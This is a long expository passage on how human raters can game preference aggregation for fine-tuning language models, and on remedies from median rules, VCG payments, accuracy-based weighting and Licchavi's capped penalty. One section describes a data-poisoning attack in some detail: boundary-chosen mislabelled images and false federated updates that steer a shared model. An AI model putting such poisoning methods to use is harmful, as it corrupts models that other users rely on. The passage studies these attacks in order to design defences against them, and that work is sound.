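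Some developers try to protect minorities by choosing the response that is best for the worst-off rater. Ann's lie works against this method too. Suppose Ben's weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Honest reports lead to A, which gives each of them 0.5, while B would give Ben only 0.375. If Ann reports the false weights, she appears to get nothing from A, so the developer chooses B to help her.

### A lie about a feature nobody cares about

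One rater can do far more harm than Ann does. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case with three features, shown here with eleven raters.

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

Ten raters have a weight of 0.1 on feature 1 and care about nothing else. The eleventh rater has a weight of 1 on feature 2. Nobody cares about feature 3. If all the raters report honestly, A has a total reward of 0.99 and B has 0.1, so the developer chooses A.

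The eleventh rater then reports a weight of 1 on feature 3 and none on feature 2. B's reported total rises to 0.995, and the developer chooses it. The lie gains this rater 0.1, but the true total reward is now only 0.1, about 90% less than the raters could have had. If B's score on feature 2 is even smaller, the true total can be arbitrarily close to zero, and the rater still gains by lying.

More data would not help, because the example assumes that the developer learns the reported weights exactly. Limiting the size of the reported weights wouldn't help either, since the false weight is no larger than the true one. However, the example depends on the other raters having weak preferences. If each of the ten had a weight of 1 on feature 1, A's total would be 9.9, and one rater with a weight of 1 could not outvote them.

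### The price of strategyproofness

A developer might respond by insisting on a strategyproof method, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every such method does badly for some set of preferences. In the worst case with k raters, its social welfare falls short of the best possible by at least (k − 1)/k, on a scale where a rater's favourite response is worth 1. The raters then get at most 1/k of the welfare they could have had, or a tenth if there are ten raters.

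The proof turns an election into a training problem. There is one prompt, and each candidate becomes a response with its own feature. Each voter becomes a rater who puts a weight of 1 on their favourite, slightly less on their second choice and almost nothing on the rest, in order of preference. The raters rank the responses exactly as the voters rank the candidates, so a strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof voting rule either always follows the same voter or has at most two possible winners.

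Both kinds of rule can fail badly. Suppose a rule follows one of ten raters, who likes response *a* best and *b* almost as much, while the other nine like *b* best and *a* least. The rule picks *a*, which gives an average utility of 0.1, when *b* would have given nearly 1. A rule limited to two responses fails when all the raters have the same two favourites and the rule can't pick either of them.

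Choosing a rater at random does not avoid the problem. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1, and share a second choice, worth 0.99, while every other option is worth almost nothing to them. A random rater never picks the second choice, because it is nobody's favourite. The rater who decides gets 1, the other nine get almost nothing, and average utility is again about 0.1. A later theorem of Gibbard's shows that every strategyproof rule involving chance is a mixture of such single-rater rules and rules limited to two outcomes. When there are many possible compromises, the two-outcome rules will rarely include the right one.

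The theorem concerns the worst case, and raters usually agree with each other more than they do in that case. But it shows that no strategyproof method can be close to optimal for all possible preferences, however much data the developer collects.

### The pessimistic median

To do better, a developer has to restrict the situations the method must handle. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates). This method needs no payments to the raters and has four steps.

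1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
2. Work out the range of weights that remain plausible for each rater. The range narrows as the rater answers more questions.
3. Take one plausible set of weights from each rater and find the median on each feature. Doing this for every combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the plausible median that is worst for it, and choose the policy with the highest score.

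The last step is the pessimistic one. It avoids policies that look good only because the raters' comparisons hardly tested them.

Raters can manipulate a separate median on each feature if the features interact, so the method also assumes that the policy can set its average score on each feature independently. For example, if average scores for brevity and humour both range from −1 to 1, the policy must be able to achieve every combination of the two.

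Under this assumption, the best policy maximizes every feature whose median weight is positive and minimizes every feature whose median weight is negative. Suppose three raters have weights of −0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 on humour. The median is −0.2, so the policy minimizes humour, and the third rater cannot change that by reporting 0.6 or even 600. If the developer used the average instead, a report of 0.6 would make the weight positive.

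Each feature is thus decided by a majority vote between more and less, which is strategyproof. The elections in the impossibility proof do not fit this pattern, because the developer cannot set the features independently when making one response more likely always makes the others less likely.

Many real features conflict in the same way. For example, a response can hardly be both as brief and as detailed as possible. The assumption applies only to averages over all prompts, but a policy that is brief on some prompts and detailed on others would still have middling averages on both features. Results also depend on how the developer defines the features. In a system like PReF, two equally accurate sets of features can give different medians, and so different policies.

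### What raters can still gain

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be every rater's best strategy under the independence assumption. With weights estimated from n comparisons, rater i can gain at most

constant × κ_i × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the number of features, and κ_i is large when the rater's questions reveal little about some of the policies the developer could choose. Raters can't change κ_i, because it depends on the questions and not on the answers. Asking each rater four times as many questions roughly halves the limit.

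The remaining incentive is to exaggerate, and it comes from uncertainty about a rater's weights. A rater with a true weight of 0.05 on humour may appear to dislike it because of a few chance answers. Answering as if the weight were 0.5 makes this mistake less likely. PReF's users had a similar reason to exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that exaggeration does not weaken their welfare guarantee, because raters still have no reason to reverse the sign of a weight.

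That guarantee limits the gap between the policy's social welfare and the best possible to

c × √(d log(k/δ)/k) + c′ × k × √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where c is a constant and c′ depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the average, and shrinks as more raters take part. The second allows for errors in the estimated weights, and grows with the number of raters unless each answers more questions. To keep it steady when the number of raters doubles, each has to answer about four times as many questions, or eight times as many in total. The formula is only an upper limit, so a developer might need fewer in practice.

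The first term also requires the median weight to approach the average as raters join. This happens when weights are spread symmetrically, but not when a minority cares much more than everyone else. Suppose two-thirds of raters have a weight of −0.1 on a feature and one-third have a weight of 1. In a large group, the median is −0.1 but the average is about 0.27. The method minimizes a feature that would raise social welfare, and adding more raters in the same proportions would not correct this.

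### Describing a model by its effect on welfare

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the problem of estimating weights and ask how a developer should combine them. They treat each request to the finished model as a choice between two responses, y and y′. A model's impact is then

ψ = average over requests of (p − ½)(φ(y) − φ(y′))

where p is the probability that the model gives y. A person's welfare, compared with choosing responses by coin flip, is w · ψ, where w is that person's weights.

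In the earlier example, response A scored 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for detail, and response B scored 0.3 and 0.9. The difference is (0.5, −0.7), so a model that always gives A has an impact of (0.25, −0.35) on that request. Compared with a coin flip, a user with weights of 2 for brevity and 1 for detail gains 0.15, and a user with the reverse weights loses 0.45.

A language model may have billions of parameters, but its impact alone determines each person's welfare. The achievable impacts form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Finding the model with the highest social welfare is therefore a standard problem of maximizing a linear function over this set.

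The earlier rule about menus has a short proof in these terms. If a person's report cannot change their menu of impacts, and the procedure always gives them the best impact from that menu, lying cannot help them. Conversely, if a procedure is strategyproof, let the menu be every impact the person could bring about by changing their report. An honest report must lead to the best of these, because otherwise some lie would do better.

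In the first example, Ann's menu contains both A and B, since she can get either one by changing her report. If she reports honestly, she gets A even though she prefers B, so the procedure fails the test. When a developer knows the reported weights and uses medians, a rater's vote on humour either makes no difference or decides between the two extremes. In both cases, an honest report gives the rater the best available result.

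### Voting on each request, or choosing a rater at random

Wojtowicz and colleagues use this rule to identify procedures that give people no reason to misreport their preferences. In one group of procedures, each person's weights only determine which of the two responses they vote for on each request. The developer can combine the votes in any way that never makes a response less likely when it gains a vote. The developer could use a majority vote or choose each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes.

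A person gains nothing by exaggerating, because a strong preference and a weak one produce the same vote. They also cannot influence the outcome of one request by voting falsely on another, because the developer counts the votes on each request separately.

These procedures avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because people choose between only two responses for each request. A chatbot can respond to a prompt in many ways, and the theorem applies once people vote on three or more responses.

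Random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person chosen at random, still gives people no reason to misreport their preferences with any number of responses, provided the developer sets each person's chance of being chosen before anyone reports. Running a separate model for everyone who might be chosen would be awkward, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can randomize its responses to give every person the same average welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

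The drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores how much people care. Suppose nine people value response A one unit more than response B, and a tenth values B ten units more than A. B produces one more unit of total welfare, but random dictatorship chooses A 90% of the time. A coin flip would produce more total welfare on average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the loss on four sets of real choices: which patient should get a kidney, which organizations should get donated food, whom a self-driving car should spare and which chatbot response was better. The margin in the table is the average gap between the majority's and minority's shares, so 0.60 means a split of 80% to 20%.

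| Choices | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Self-driving cars | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The chatbot data came from 2,387 people. With that many raters, the worst-case loss in Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem is more than 99.9%. That figure is not directly comparable with the one from the chatbot data, because the theorem allows more than two responses, but real disagreements seem much milder than the ones in the proof.

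A 26% loss is still substantial, and part of it comes from following the minority on some requests. A majority vote on each request would avoid that and would also be strategyproof in this model, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. They also assumed that the recorded choices were honest, so the figures measure the welfare lost by using a strategyproof procedure but not the welfare it would save by preventing lies.

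Total welfare can also hide harm to particular people. On the chatbot data, some people did worse than they would have with coin flips, both under random dictatorship and when the developer maximized total welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set a minimum level of welfare for each person, which somewhat lowers the average. But their method gives more influence to people whose reported weights suggest they would otherwise fall below the minimum. Unless the developer can check those weights, people may have a reason to exaggerate how badly a model serves them.

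### When the strength of a preference counts

The two papers seem to disagree about standard training. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods reward users for lying, while Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that standard training can become strategyproof.

The standard method pools everyone's comparisons and fits one set of weights, without recording who gave which answer. If the requests used in training resemble those the model later receives, the result has the same effect as picking a rater at random for each request and copying that rater's answer. A rater's influence therefore depends on how consistently they choose the response they prefer.

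Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater who values response A 0.5 units more than response B chooses A about 62% of the time. This rater can pull the trained model further towards A by always choosing it. A rater who values A 5 units more already chooses it 99.3% of the time and has almost nothing to gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that exaggerating more always helps a little more, so no particular lie is best. But if honest raters always choose the response they prefer, standard training is strategyproof, because they could only lie by reversing some of their answers, which would make the model worse for them.

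Someone who slightly prefers A and says so every time is answering the question truthfully. Their answers count as an exaggerated report only because, under the Bradley–Terry model, consistent answers imply a strong preference.

Welfare can still fall when raters always choose the response they prefer. Suppose nine raters value A 0.2 more than B, and a tenth values B 5 more than A. If their answers reflect the strength of their preferences, they choose A 49.6% of the time overall, and the trained model leans very slightly towards B. If they always choose the response they prefer, A's share rises to 90%, although B's total value to the raters is 3.2 higher. Standard training becomes strategyproof only by losing the information that the tenth rater cares much more.

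Real raters fall in between. In the kidney study, participants changed their answer 6.9% of the time when they saw the same comparison again. They were fairly decisive, but answering consistently would still have given them slightly more influence.

Decisive raters are not enough if the developer then picks the highest-scoring response from a longer list. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that standard training implicitly combines preferences by Borda count. If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, a response effectively earns a point each time a rater chooses it.

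Suppose three raters compare four responses, and a response earns one point each time a rater prefers it to another. One rater ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, and the other two rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*. If everyone answers honestly, *b* wins with 8 points to *a*'s 7. If the first rater falsely reports preferring both *c* and *d* to *b*, then *b* drops to 6 points and *a* wins. The lie works even though the scoring ignores how strong each preference is.

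Such a lie would backfire in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, where a request might offer only *b* and *c*. The first rater's false answer would then make the finished model more likely to give *c*, which that rater likes less. The proof that standard training becomes strategyproof therefore depends on two conditions: raters always choose the response they prefer, and the finished model chooses between two responses at a time, with some randomness. A developer who trains a chatbot to give the highest-scoring response to every prompt breaks the second condition. Ann's lie also worked because the developer always chose the response with the highest total.

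Raters must also have no control over how often their own answers count. Paid raters who work through an assigned list come close to meeting this condition, but users who can press thumbs-up or thumbs-down whenever they like can gain influence by rating more responses.

### When each user has personal weights

These limits are much less severe for a system that gives each user their own policy, because each policy then depends on only one rater's weights. With one rater, (k − 1)/k is zero, so strategyproofness need not reduce welfare.

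The limits still apply to whatever users share, such as the default weights an assistant uses for new users. Existing users no longer receive these defaults, but some may care what newcomers are told about, say, politics. If the assistant sets the defaults by averaging everyone's weights, these users have a reason to exaggerate. But if it also uses their reports to personalize their own replies, exaggerating makes those replies worse, which gives them a reason to be honest. They could avoid the worse replies by lying from a second account.

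This conflict does not arise with a median on each feature, provided the independence assumption holds. If the assistant learns the reported weights exactly, an honest report gets a user the best personal replies and also moves the defaults as far in the user's preferred direction as any report could. A developer might therefore personalize as much as possible and settle the rest through separate two-option votes, such as one on whether the assistant should warn new users before giving medical information.

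The reward features are harder to protect. Both papers assume that the features are fixed, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees become approximate if training changes the features. But in PReF and in Barreto and colleagues' system, raters' comparisons determine what the features measure. Suppose a group of raters always prefers responses that are both blunt and politically one-sided. Training might combine the two qualities into a single feature, so that later users who want blunt replies also get one-sided ones, even if they report their weights honestly. Neither paper's theorems limit how much a group could gain by distorting the features.

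## Payments that reward honest preference reports

Without payments, a strategyproof method for training a shared model can fall far short of the best possible social welfare. A developer can avoid that loss by charging participants. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for organizations that share a language model.

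They have in mind groups such as the hospitals in a city or the departments of a company, which have similar values but different priorities. Training a separate model for each would cost too much, so a provider trains one for all of them. Each group reports how many members it has and supplies a reward model that describes what they want. The provider then looks for the model that maximizes

sum over groups of (reported size × average reward) − penalty

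The average reward is what one member of the group can expect from the model's responses. The penalty grows as training moves the model further from its starting point.

### What each group pays

The provider charges each group for the loss that its report imposes on the others. Economists call this the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it between 1961 and 1973. Group i pays

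(the others' welfare if the provider had trained without i) − (the others' welfare under the model it did train)

Both terms depend on what the other groups report. In Sun and colleagues' version, the terms also include the penalty, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each have ten doctors, and the provider can choose between two models. Each doctor assigns each model a value between 0 and 1, and the table shows the totals.

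| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 10 |
| South | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 13 |

If both hospitals are honest, the provider chooses Model 1 and North gets 6. Without payments, North can do better by claiming that Model 1 is worthless to it. The reported total for Model 1 then drops to 10, so the provider chooses Model 2. North gets 10 instead of 6, but the hospitals' true total falls from 16 to 13.

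With payments, an honest North pays nothing, because South would have gotten Model 1 even without North. If North lies, South gets 3 instead of 10, so North pays 7 and is left with 3. An honest South pays 4 and keeps 6 of its 10, because without South the provider would have chosen Model 2, which is worth 4 more to North.

North effectively chooses between Model 1 at a price of 0 and Model 2 at a price of 7. South's report sets those prices, and North's report only determines which model it buys. For either model, North's value minus the price equals the two hospitals' total value minus 10 (the most South could get). The provider picks the model with the higher reported total, so North does best by reporting its own values truthfully. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply because it assumes participants can have any preferences, whereas here everyone prefers to pay less.

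### When lying pays, and what payments guarantee

North had to exaggerate enough to change the provider's choice, so it needed some idea of what South would report. In real training, lying is easier. Sun and colleagues consider a group that prefers some responses to others and gives every response a reward above zero. They prove that, without payments, such a group can always gain by understating the reward of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. Training shifts the probabilities of responses gradually, so even a slight lie helps. The proof assumes that the trained model has some chance of producing every response. If a group's least favourite response already has a reward of zero, the group can gain from other lies under a further condition, which Sun and colleagues argue is very likely to hold.

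With these payments, reporting its preferences and size honestly is optimal for every group, whatever the others report, and an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. For the most common penalties, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can change a group's payment only by an amount that doesn't depend on that group's own report.

These payments may not cover the provider's costs. In the example, the provider collects 4, whatever the training cost. It could add a fixed fee without giving anyone a reason to lie, but some groups might then pay more than the model is worth to them.

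The guarantee still approximately holds when the provider's copies of the reward models have small errors. If each copy is wrong by at most ε on every response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. With an error of 0.02, a hospital with ten doctors could gain at most 0.4, compared with a value of 10 for the best possible model. However, this error limit must hold for every possible response, including very odd ones, which is hard to ensure with a learned reward model.

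Sun and colleagues also assume that each group can supply a complete reward model. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* instead calculates similar payments from comparisons between two options. Quadrupling the number of questions roughly halves the most a participant can gain by lying. The paper tests this method on simulated households that adjust their electricity use for a grid operator. After 1,000 questions, the most profitable of four lies gained a household at most 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the operator paid households the costs their answers implied. PReF, by comparison, asks each user 10 to 20 questions.

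### Tests on a language model

Sun and colleagues tested their payments on Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023. In the first task, one group wanted harmless responses and the other wanted funny ones. In the second, the groups disagreed about whether summaries should be faithful or well written. To save computing time, the researchers trained one model for each goal, blended the two in different proportions and let the provider choose among the blends.

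The experiments tested two kinds of lie. A group could overstate its size, or it could report a reward model that gave lower scores to whatever the other group liked. Both lies got the group a model it preferred, but the higher payments cancelled the gain in every setting tested.

Another test used scores published by other researchers for models trained to be helpful, harmless or funny. Three groups, with 4, 5 and 3 members, each cared about one of these qualities. The table shows what happened when the group that wanted helpfulness misreported its size.

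| Reported size | Value of the model to the group | Payment | Value minus payment | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.51 |
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 6 | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Honest reporting was bound to do best in these tests, because the proof covers any choice from a fixed set of models. The more informative result is that, without payments, the group more than tripled the value it got from the model by doubling its reported size, which cut total welfare by a third. No real organizations took part, so the tests can't show whether people would understand the payment rule well enough to trust it.

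### Adjusting influence instead of charging

Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, object that paying mobile users for each query is costly and that most payment schemes consider only a single round of reports. Extending their 2025 conference paper, they instead change how much each user's reports count.

For example, drivers might tell a navigation app how likely it is that a road is congested. The platform takes a weighted average of their reports and uses it to fine-tune a language model. Later, road sensors reveal the correct answer, and the platform updates each driver's weight:

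new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 if the road was congested and 0 if not. The constant α controls how quickly inaccurate workers lose influence.

A driver who thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion expects a squared error of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Honesty therefore gives the highest expected weight. Other rules that reward accuracy can encourage misreporting. If the platform gives a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of up to 0.5, and 0 otherwise, a worker who believes the probability is 60% expects a weight of 0.3 by reporting 60% and 0.6 by reporting 80%.

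Hao and Duan also prove that the platform will do nearly as well as if it had known from the start which worker was the most accurate. With N workers and T rounds, its total squared error exceeds that worker's by at most

3 × √(T × ln N / 2)

For 50 workers, this comes to 0.13 per round over 1,000 rounds and 0.013 over 100,000. Someone who always answered 50% would have a squared error of 0.25, so the guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. If the sensors are wrong with probability ε, the best lie differs from the worker's true belief by at most ε, and the limit on the average error rises by 2ε. A variant that consults only one worker per round has a guarantee that improves at the same rate.

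In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a 2019 model, to judge whether a radio channel was in use. Their method did best of the six they compared.

The method depends on two assumptions that rarely hold for an assistant's users. One is that the platform can eventually check the answer, but it cannot check, for example, whether a response should have been funnier. If the platform treats the majority view as correct, workers gain by copying the majority, as Hao and Duan prove for one common method. For questions with no checkable answer, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to schemes such as the Bayesian truth serum, which bring back payments and base them on how a person's answer compares with other people's.

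The other assumption is that workers want influence for its own sake. A resident who wants less traffic on their street may report congestion that isn't there and accept the loss of influence. The groups that Sun and colleagues study care about what the model does, and the payments address that motive directly. Concentrating influence on one accurate worker would also defeat the purpose of a system meant to reflect many people's tastes, though it makes sense for questions of fact.

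### From a few hospitals to millions of accounts

Payments are well suited to a model that serves a handful of hospitals, because the provider knows who they are, can bill them under a contract, and can expect them to work out what a better model is worth. The provider of an assistant with millions of users has none of these advantages.

Fake accounts are the most serious problem, because they can eliminate the payments. Suppose North also registers a hospital that doesn't exist, and both accounts report values of 0 for Model 1 and 10 for Model 2. The reported totals are now 10 and 23, so the provider chooses Model 2. Without one of North's accounts, Model 2 would still win by 13 to 10. Neither account changes the outcome on its own, so neither pays anything. North gets a value of 10 for free, compared with 6 if it had reported honestly.

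Changing the payment formula does not solve this. *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice* (Lesca, Todo and Yokoo, 2014) shows that in almost any situation where everyone shares one outcome, no procedure can simultaneously maximize total welfare, remove the motive to create fake identities, and ensure that honest participants never lose by taking part.

Supporters of VCG can reply that the attack is risky. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) points out that a bidder who doesn't know what others will bid in an auction may lose by using false names. North faces the same risk. If South valued Model 1 at 20 instead of 10, North's two accounts would still win Model 2, but each would pay 7, leaving North with a loss of 4. However, a third fake account would bring the payments back to zero, so this reply is convincing only if accounts are hard to get.

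*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) therefore analyses what happens when each identity has a cost. In the original example, North gains 4 from its fake hospital, so a cost above 4 would deter the attack. Registering a convincing fake hospital probably costs more than the attack is worth, but opening another chatbot account costs almost nothing.

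The provider could also check identities. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) notes that puzzles designed to keep out bots don't stop a person from opening several accounts by hand, and that a few accounts may be enough to manipulate the system. Stricter checks put people off, so Conitzer and Yokoo expect organizations that want as many users as possible to avoid them. As a compromise, Conitzer proposes in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* that the provider check only whether selected sets of reports came from different people. This could reduce the number of checks, but some users would still have to prove who they are.

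Identity checks don't prevent collusion between real people. If two real groups both want Model 2, they can agree to exaggerate, and each group's exaggeration reduces or removes the other's payment. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* lists collusion among losing bidders as a weakness of VCG auctions, along with low revenue and bidders' use of several identities. Large groups of users could coordinate this way through social media, and they would be hard to distinguish from people who independently want the same model.

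Unequal wealth causes a different problem, because VCG payments treat what a participant would pay as the measure of what they value. A rich user's mild preference can therefore outweigh a poor user's strong one. Sun and colleagues reduce this effect by putting every group's rewards on the same scale, so that a group can't gain influence by reporting larger numbers. But the payments still treat a unit of money as worth the same to everyone. Suppose North is rich and would pay two units of money for each point of value. Model 2 is then worth 20 to North and costs 7, leaving 13, while Model 1 is worth 12 and costs nothing. North will therefore lie and pay the charge, which lowers the doctors' total value from 16 to 13.

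The provider has to calculate what would have happened without each group, which takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare the final model with versions it saved during training, which requires no extra runs. This no longer strictly guarantees honesty, because a group's own report affects the saved versions, though Sun and colleagues argue that the connection is too complicated to exploit in practice. Alternatively, the provider can stop each extra run early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave it owing some groups money.

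Even if the provider stopped each run early, it would still need a million extra runs for a million accounts. Using saved versions of the model would avoid those runs, but one person among a million affects the model so little that errors in measuring everyone else's welfare would probably hide the effect. For three hospitals, the provider needs only three extra runs.

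## Licchavi: personal models and a shared model learned together

Licchavi is a method that limits each user's effect on a shared model without charging them for it, which would be impractical for an assistant with millions of accounts. It learns a personal model for each user and a shared model for everyone at the same time, so a user's answers affect both.

A community can use the shared model for common decisions, such as which posts a social network should remove. It also helps users who have answered too few questions for the system to learn their preferences from those answers alone. A user who distorts the shared model can therefore change other people's personal models too.

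### How one user can take over the shared model

Several common methods choose the personal models and the shared model together to minimize

sum over users of [misfit to the user's answers + λ × (personal model − shared model)²]

The misfit is small when the personal model explains the user's answers well. The squared penalty keeps the personal and shared models close, and λ sets its strength. A user's personal model stays near the shared one when they have given few answers, and can differ more as they give more. With this penalty, the best shared model is the average of the personal models, so a user can move it any distance by exaggerating.

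Suppose six users each have a setting for one feature. Four want 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and have answered enough questions to fix their personal settings. The fifth wants 0.9 and has also answered many questions. The sixth is a newcomer who has given one answer, which implies 0.2, and has a personal setting halfway between 0.2 and the shared setting.

| Setting the fifth user reports | Shared setting | Newcomer's personal setting |
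|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (honest) | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 3.85 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 7.7 | 1.60 | 0.90 |

The fifth user's best lie depends on their goal. To get a shared setting of 0.9, they report 3.85. If they care only about what the newcomer sees, they report 7.7, which pushes the shared setting well past 0.9.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) tested such an attack on a program that recognizes handwritten digits. Ten honest users each had 6,000 correctly labelled images. A strategic user tried to make the shared model read each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0, and succeeded with the squared penalty. A variant of the attack also worked on the average of the other users' personal models.

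### Why false answers are enough

This first test used federated learning, in which users' devices keep their own data and send only proposed changes to the shared model. The strategic user gave no false answers, but their device sent false changes. In each round, the device worked out the other users' effect on the shared model from the model's last movement, then sent a change that cancelled that effect and moved the model to the target.

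Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a user can manipulate the shared model without tampering with the training process. Whenever false updates converge and bring the model to some target, a set of false answers can bring it as close to that target as the user likes. This addresses an objection from some researchers, who had dismissed the threat of false updates as unrealistic because sending them requires tampering with training on machines that are mostly trustworthy.

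The first of the proof's two steps shows that a steady false update has the same effect as a fixed false personal model. In the six-user example, when the shared setting is 0.9, the settings of everyone but the fifth user lie a total of 2.95 below it. The fifth user balances their pull with a personal setting of 3.85, which is 2.95 above the shared one.

Second, the user can make the system learn that false model by answering every question as if the model were their own. This works because a good personalized system learns any user's model accurately once the user has given enough consistent answers. A developer can't remove this property without making the system worse for honest users.

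In a second test, the strategic user only supplied mislabelled images. Although the honest users supplied 60,000 images, 2,000 mislabelled ones were enough to make the shared model misread the digits as intended. The researchers chose images close to the boundaries between digits in the false model, because labels for such images give the most information about it. Some of the images had pixel values outside the normal range, which a filter could catch. Another version used only normal values and worked equally well, but needed many more images.

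Discarding unusual data may exclude users who simply hold a minority view. On a question such as which words are abusive, there is no correct answer that would distinguish these users from manipulators. Penalizing the distance between the models instead of its square avoids this problem because it limits everyone's influence without excluding anyone. When Farhadkhani and colleagues made this change, the attack with false updates failed.

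### How Licchavi caps each user's pull

Licchavi, which three of the same researchers proposed in 2021 and later revised with Leo Serena, uses a penalty of this kind. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproof Learning*, choose the models that minimize

Σ_n L(θ_n | D_n) + w Σ_n Σ_i √(δ_n² + (θ_ni − ρ_i)²)

Here θ_n is user n's personal model and ρ is the shared model. In a system like PReF, θ_n could be the user's weights and ρ a default set of weights. D_n is the set of answers the user has given, and L measures how badly the personal model fits them.

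The second part, the penalty, compares the personal and shared models on each feature i separately, and w caps how hard any user can pull on a feature. The number δ_n smooths the penalty near zero. It equals δ_c/√(1 + number of answers), where δ_c is a constant that the developer chooses, so the smoothing weakens as the user answers more questions.

If a user's personal setting is a distance z from the shared one, the user pulls on the shared setting with a force of

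w × z / √(δ_n² + z²)

This can't exceed w, however large z becomes. Under the squared penalty, the force is 2λz, which has no limit. The table compares the two when w and λ are 1 and δ_n is 0.1.

| Distance from the shared setting | Pull under the squared penalty | Pull under Licchavi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 1.00 |

With the five experienced users from the earlier example, Licchavi gives a shared setting of 0.305 if the fifth user honestly reports 0.9, and 0.306 if that user reports 3.5 or a million. This small gain from exaggerating disappears as the user gives more answers, because an honest report then already has the maximum influence on the shared setting. Licchavi behaves much like the median and shares its drawback of largely ignoring how far away the outlying users are.

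Users who have answered fewer questions have less influence on the shared model. If δ_c is 1, a user whose personal setting is 0.2 from the shared one pulls with a force of 0.51 after 8 answers and 0.89 after 99. Farhadkhani and colleagues justify this because the system is less certain what users with few answers want. The rule gives people who care about the shared model a reason to answer more questions, but the cap still applies to them.

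The cap also protects personal models, because the shared model can't pull on any of them with a force above w. A user who gives enough honest answers will therefore get an accurate personal model whatever others report, even if the shared model doesn't match their preferences. With the squared penalty, the number of answers needed depends on how far others have moved the shared model.

### When honesty is the best strategy

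Farhadkhani and colleagues consider a strategic user who knows everyone else's answers and has one of two goals. The user wants either the shared model or another particular user's personal model to be as close as possible to their own preferences. They call a method α-strategyproof if, once the strategic user has given enough honest answers,

distance from the target after honest answers ≤ (1 + α) × distance after any lie

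apart from an error as small as one likes. With α at 0, lying gains nothing. With α at 0.25, the best lie can reduce the distance by at most 20%.

In general, Licchavi isn't α-strategyproof for any α, because in some situations a user can lie to bring the model closer to their preferences by an arbitrarily large factor.

When features interact, a user can gain by misreporting preferences. Suppose the shared model starts at 0 on both brevity and detail, and a user wants 3 on brevity and 0.2 on detail. The other users' answers make it hard to raise both features together but easy to raise one while lowering the other. If the user answers honestly, pulling up on both with full force, each rises by only 0.1, which leaves the model 2.90 from the user's target. If the user pretends to dislike detail, pulling up on brevity and down on detail, brevity rises by 0.9 and detail falls by 0.9, which leaves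 the model 2.37 from the target. The false answers bring the model 18% closer to the target, even though the user wants slightly more detail.

Licchavi is strategyproof for the shared model if each user's misfit splits into separate parts, one for each feature, and if enough answers reliably reveal the user's preferences. On a single feature, honesty is best for the same reason as with the median. A strategic user can move the shared setting only within some range, and an honest report moves it to the point in that range nearest to what they want.

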